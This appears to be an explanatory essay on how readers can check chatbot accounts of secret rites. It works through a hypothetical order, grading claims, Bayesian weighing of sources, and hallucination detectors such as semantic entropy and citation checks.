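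People break promises of secrecy for different reasons, and the reason affects what they are likely to get wrong. The Bengal study quotes a researcher who had promised his friends among the Bauls, a community of mystics and singers, to keep their practices secret. He published his findings anyway because he thought the practices could help limit population growth. He therefore had a reason to make the Bauls' methods look effective, though no obvious reason to slander the Bauls themselves.

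Urban doubts that there is an easy solution. He proposes that scholars study how a group conceals, advertises and passes on its secret, and pay less attention to what the secret is. He takes this approach from the sociologist Georg Simmel, who treated secrecy as a social form that works in much the same way whatever it hides. Urban traces how the Church of Scientology advertised its upper levels, how members displayed their rank, how lawyers fought over the texts, how leaks made the levels an embarrassment, and how the church came to play them down. A 2009 catalogue, for example, offered jewellery for people on these levels, from a $150 pendant to a $3,200 bracelet with diamonds. A scholar can learn much about status in the church from that catalogue without knowing what any level teaches.

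This approach doesn't help a user who wants to know whether a particular detail is true. Urban does address some such questions when he compares versions of the OT VIII text and reports what former members say about them. He writes that the content of a secret is "in many cases" unknowable or ethically problematic, which leaves other cases where evidence can settle the matter.

Public records can also expose errors about secret rites. Urban found advertisements from the early 1970s that listed OT VIII at $500 but "not yet released". By 1978 the price was $1,326.65, and the level was still listed as available only "when released". If a chatbot said that someone completed OT VIII in 1975, the church's advertising would contradict it.

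### Checking one claim at a time

*From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) argues that AI systems which search the web and write long reports should link every key claim to specific evidence and show contradictions instead of smoothing them over. A reader can do the same by hand with a chatbot's account of a rite.

Suppose a chatbot says this about the hypothetical order with the 1920 pamphlet: "Candidates kneel, swear to shield one another from the police, hear a lecture and drink from a silver cup." A reader could check the claim in six steps.

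1. Split the answer into single claims. This sentence makes four claims about what candidates do, and a fifth that all four things happen in the same ceremony. The fifth is easy to overlook, but it is the one that exposes a composite account.
2. Give each claim a date and a place. "Candidates kneel" could refer to one lodge in 1920 or to every lodge today, and the evidence for the first may be useless for the second.
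3. Find the earliest source. A website may cite a book, which may in turn rely on the pamphlet.
4. Test whether the sources are independent. Shared misprints, unusual phrases and omissions suggest that one writer copied another. If two accounts differ in wording and each contains details missing from the other, they are more likely to be independent.
5. Look for official partial disclosure. An organisation that keeps its ceremony secret may still publish an outline, a list of promises or the date of a revision.
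6. Grade each claim as documented, probable, disputed or unknown.

A claim is documented if an official statement or an authenticated text supports it for the stated date. A lawsuit can authenticate a leaked text, as happened with some Scientology texts. A claim is probable if at least two independent sources support it and nothing serious counts against it. It is disputed if sources contradict each other and no independent evidence resolves the contradiction, and unknown if there is no useful evidence either way.

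Suppose the reader in the example also finds a 1962 book, the order's website, and a member's diary that his family published after his death.

| Claim | Earliest source | Other evidence | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates knelt for the oath before 1990 | The 1920 pamphlet | A diary entry about an admission in 1955; the 1962 book, which copies the pamphlet | Probable |
| They swore to shield one another from the police | The 1920 pamphlet | The 1962 book; a denial by the order in 1921 | Disputed |
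| Candidates have heard a lecture since 1990 | The order's website | None needed | Documented |
| Candidates drink from a silver cup | None found | None | Unknown |
| The oath and the lecture belong to the same ceremony | The chatbot's answer | The website says that the lecture replaced the oath | Documented as false |

The lack of a source doesn't prove that the chatbot invented the cup. As with the Berndts' book, silence counts against a claim only to the extent that the sources would have mentioned the thing if it existed. A pamphleteer who described the whole ceremony would probably have mentioned a cup, but he could not have known about one that the order introduced in 1990.

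Claims described as "disputed" and "unknown" may be equally probable, but only the disputed ones come with evidence for a reader to examine, and it falls on both sides.

Splitting an answer into separate claims also shows how quickly small doubts add up. If an account makes five independent claims, each 87% likely to be true, the chance that all five are true is about 50% (0.87⁵).

### How much each source adds

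The ratio from the Warhammer example also shows how far a source should change a reader's mind:

odds after = odds before × *P*(source makes the claim | true) / *P*(source makes the claim | false)

Suppose a reader initially gives the claim that candidates knelt for the old oath a probability of 30%, or odds of 3 to 7. The reader also thinks the pamphlet was four times more likely to mention kneeling if candidates knelt than if they did not. These numbers are invented for illustration.

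- The pamphlet changes the odds to 12 to 7, a probability of 63%.
- The diary, if it is independent and equally informative, changes them to 48 to 7, or 87%.
- The 1962 book adds nothing. Its author copied the pamphlet and would have repeated the claim whether it was true or false, so the ratio is 1. With only the pamphlet and the book, the probability stays at 63%.

A reader often can't tell whether a second source copied the first. Suppose there is an even chance that it did. A copyist always repeats the claim, while an independent writer mentions kneeling 40% of the time if it happened and 10% if it didn't. The probability that the second source makes the claim is then 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.70 if the claim is true and 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.55 if it is false. The ratio is about 1.27, which raises a 63% probability only to 69%. A source with an even chance of being a copy therefore provides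 much less than half as much evidence as an independent one.

The same page of a pamphlet can be good evidence for one detail and almost worthless for another. The ratio of four was reasonable for kneeling because an opponent had little to gain by inventing it, but he might have printed the charge about the police even if it was false. If he had a 90% chance of making that charge when it was true and a 75% chance when it was false, the ratio would be 1.2, and the pamphlet would raise the probability of the charge only from 30% to 34%.

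The starting figure matters too. A reader who began at 10% would reach 31% after the pamphlet and 64% after the diary. Two careful people can disagree just because they started from different figures, and an answer that gave only a final percentage would not show why.

Finally, the 87% applies to the ceremony at the time the sources described it. If there were an even chance that the 1990 revision kept the kneeling, the probability that candidates kneel today would be about 44%. A chatbot that changed "knelt" to "kneel" would turn a probable claim into one that is more likely false than true.

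### What a refusal to comment shows

Suppose the reader asks the order whether candidates knelt, and the order declines to comment. If it declines equally often for true and false claims, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the probability that the claim is true stays at 30%.

Some groups are less consistent about refusing to comment. If a group refused to comment on 95% of true claims and 60% of false ones, and denied the rest, a refusal would raise the chance that a claim is true from 30% to about 40%. A denial would be stronger evidence, lowering the chance from 30% to about 5%.

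These percentages are hard to estimate for a real group because few groups leave a record of how they responded to many claims that later proved true or false.

A refusal can also depend on who asks and who else is present, so it may not indicate whether the claim is true. A participant in the Bengal research explained that a guru who is asked a question in front of another guru will probably avoid answering or use metaphors. Practitioners also answer more fully if the questioner already seems to know part of the doctrine.

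Repeating a chatbot's details to a member carries an ethical risk, because the person asking may sound better informed than they are, and the member may reveal something they would have withheld from a stranger. A reader can avoid this by checking only published texts. Urban thinks it is justifiable to examine texts in the public court record, but a text's availability doesn't settle every question about whether to repeat it.

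### Asking the model again

A model that invents a detail may invent a different one next time, so a user can ask it the same question in several new conversations and compare the answers. SelfCheckGPT, a method introduced in 2023, automates this comparison. In 2024 Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues described a related method in Nature, semantic entropy, which measures how widely a model's answers vary in meaning rather than wording.

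*HalluScan* (2026), a comparison of detection methods, sets out the calculation. A program collects *K* answers to the same question. A second model then tests whether each answer implies the other, and puts answers that imply each other in the same group. If *p*ₖ is the share of answers in group *k*, the entropy is:

*H* = −Σ *p*ₖ log *p*ₖ

Dividing the entropy by log *K*, where *K* is the number of answers, gives a score between 0, when all the answers mean the same thing, and 1, when they all differ. Suppose a user asks a model ten times what candidates drink from and gets a silver cup four times, a gold goblet three times, a horn twice and a bowl once. The entropy is 1.28, and dividing it by log 10 (2.30) gives a score of 0.56. The user should not trust any of these answers without a source.

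*HalluScan* measures the entropy of whole answers, but an account of a rite may describe the lecture correctly and still get the cup wrong. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) describes a version that tests one claim at a time. This version generates 25 more answers to the same prompt, classifies each as supporting the claim, contradicting it or neutral, and calculates the entropy of how the answers are distributed across those three groups.

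This version can miss a detail that a model invents only once. If none of the 25 other answers mentions a cup, all of them count as neutral, the entropy is zero, and the detector does not flag the claim. Someone checking by hand would do better to count how many answers support the claim. A detail that appears in only 1 of 26 answers is suspicious even if the other 25 don't contradict it.

Detectors based on repeated sampling vary greatly in how well they work. Researchers usually score them by AUROC, the chance that a detector rates a randomly chosen wrong answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen right one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. *BEACON* (2026) found that semantic entropy scored only 0.60 on its benchmark and an approximation of SelfCheckGPT 0.58. Its own detector, which combines semantic entropy with 30 other signals, scored 0.82. That figure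 comes from its best run on its own benchmark, so it probably overstates the detector's performance. One of the added signals is whether the answer stays the same when the question is reworded, which a user can also check.

Other successors examine the model's internal activity. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) describes probes that estimate semantic entropy with less computation. It also mentions 2023 research that found signs that models internally represent whether a question is answerable, even while they invent an answer. That could help with a question about a cup that doesn't exist, but users of a commercial chatbot can't inspect its internal activity.

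*Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* notes that semantic entropy detects only a subset of hallucinations. Farquhar and colleagues call these confabulations, meaning arbitrary errors that change from one answer to the next. If a model invented the silver cup and mentioned it in every answer, semantic entropy would miss it, even though the cup would still be a confabulation in the broader sense of a false detail without a source.

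### Errors that a model repeats

Asking a model the same question repeatedly cannot expose an error it makes every time. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied such errors in *Too Consistent to Detect*. They recorded a model's preferred answer to each question, then generated 15 more with some randomness. They called an error self-consistent if the preferred answer was wrong and all 15 others had the same meaning.

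In a test of nine open models of different sizes on trivia and science questions, larger models made far fewer unstable errors, but about as many self-consistent ones, or slightly more. As models improve in this way, repeated sampling misses a growing share of their remaining errors. For example, if a small model made 300 unstable errors and 100 self-consistent ones, and a larger model made 100 of each, the share missed would rise from 25% to 50%.

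Tan and colleagues then tested detectors on four models. Semantic entropy scored between 0.82 and 0.92 on unstable errors, but between 0.36 and 0.54 on self-consistent ones, which is about as good as guessing or worse. This failure follows largely from the definition, because an error counts as self-consistent only if the answers agree. Other kinds of detector also did worse on self-consistent errors, which is more telling. Asking the model whether its own answer was true scored 0.67 to 0.85 on unstable errors and 0.53 to 0.75 on self-consistent ones.

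Asking a model the same question repeatedly is better at exposing some errors about secret rites than others. If the model invented a detail, such as a cup used in the rite, that detail will often change between answers, which suggests it was made up. A hostile charge that the model learned from many copies of a pamphlet will probably stay the same, and the user may mistake that consistency for confirmation.

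Outdated details fall in between. Suppose a model gives the old form of a detail 80% of the time and the current form 20%, as in the earlier example about the endowment. Ten answers would typically include eight with the old form and two with the current one, which gives a normalised entropy of only 0.22. A user who asked five times would get the old form every time in about a third of cases (0.8⁵ = 0.33). If the model always gave the most common form, repeating the question would never reveal the current one.

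*Self-Attention as Transport* (2026) points out that high semantic entropy, meaning wide variation in meaning among a model's answers, indicates uncertainty but not its cause. A model that mentions an oath in some answers and a lecture in others could be inventing both or alternating between two genuine versions. The user can tell which by looking for a dated source for each version.

Asking a different model may help more than asking the same one again. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors, meaning it gave the same wrong answer repeatedly. Tan and colleagues used this difference to improve a detector based on a model's internal activity. Adding data from a second model raised the detector's scores on self-consistent errors from 0.75–0.86 to 0.81–0.93 when they trained and tested it on the same set of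 questions.

Two models may share more errors about a secret rite than about trivia. Tan and colleagues suggest that widespread misconceptions in the training data may be one cause of self-consistent errors, though they did not establish what causes them. Models from different companies may all have learned from copies of the same exposure. If two chatbots repeat the pamphlet's charge about the police, that does not confirm it, and neither does the 1962 book. Disagreement between them is more useful because it shows that at least one is wrong or that they are describing different versions of the rite.

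### Checking the citations

A chatbot that searches the web can list its sources, which makes the third step of the procedure much easier. But *ReportBench* (2025) found that reports by such systems sometimes cited pages that did not exist or did not support the statement.

OpenAI's Deep Research, which searches the web and writes long reports, once attributed a contribution by a researcher named Kulkarni to the wrong paper. Kulkarni had published on the subject, but the report did not cite that work. *ReportBench* suggests that the model may have drawn the contribution from its training data and attached it to a paper it had found. Similarly, if a chatbot drew the pamphlet's charge from its training data and attached a link to the order's website, a hostile allegation would look like an official admission.

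*Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) puts the share of invented web addresses at 3% to 13%. It also cites tests of whether pages support the statements attached to them, with accuracy ranging from 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search. It argues that such tests overestimate reliability because they assume the pages exist. If a system invented 13% of its links and 78% of the rest supported their statements, only 68% of its citations would be sound. If it invented 3% and 94% of the rest supported their statements, the figure would be 91%. The two ranges come from different tests, so these results only illustrate how the errors combine.

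Many citation mistakes don't involve an invented statement. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) studied systems in which several AI agents search, summarise and pass their findings on. In one system, AI-Q, 84.7% of the errors in the final report arose in the agent that coordinates the others. About 31% of that agent's errors were hallucinations, and the rest were citation mistakes, such as a missing or insufficient reference. A reader who finds that a link doesn't support a claim should therefore look for another source before deciding that the chatbot made the claim up.

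Checking citations is a good way to catch invented details, because a page about the order won't mention a silver cup that the model made up. It is less useful for composite accounts, in which every detail may have an accurate citation. The reader has to compare the dates of the cited pages to notice that the order stopped using the oath when it introduced the lecture.

A citation check can miss a false exposure because the source exists and says exactly what the chatbot reports. De la Rive's book, for example, does contain the words attributed to Albert Pike. Search-based systems may not make up for this, since the experiments on conflicting web pages found that a page's relevance influenced models more than signs of its reliability. The reader still has to ask how the author could have known and whether anyone unconnected to the author says the same.

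### A model answer

A chatbot can give a useful answer about a secret rite without pretending to certainty or refusing to discuss the subject. It should say which version it is describing, where each important claim comes from and what remains uncertain. It doesn't need to quote ritual wording or give percentages, which would look more exact than the evidence allows. For the hypothetical order, a good answer would be:

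> The order does not publish its full admission ceremony. According to its website, a lecture replaced the candidates' oath in 1990. A hostile pamphlet from 1920 and a member's diary from 1955 both describe candidates kneeling to take the oath, apparently independently, so candidates probably did kneel before then. The pamphlet also alleges that candidates swore to shield one another from the police. The order denied this in 1921, and I have found no independent evidence for the allegation. I have found no source that mentions a silver cup, and I don't know what else happens in the current ceremony.
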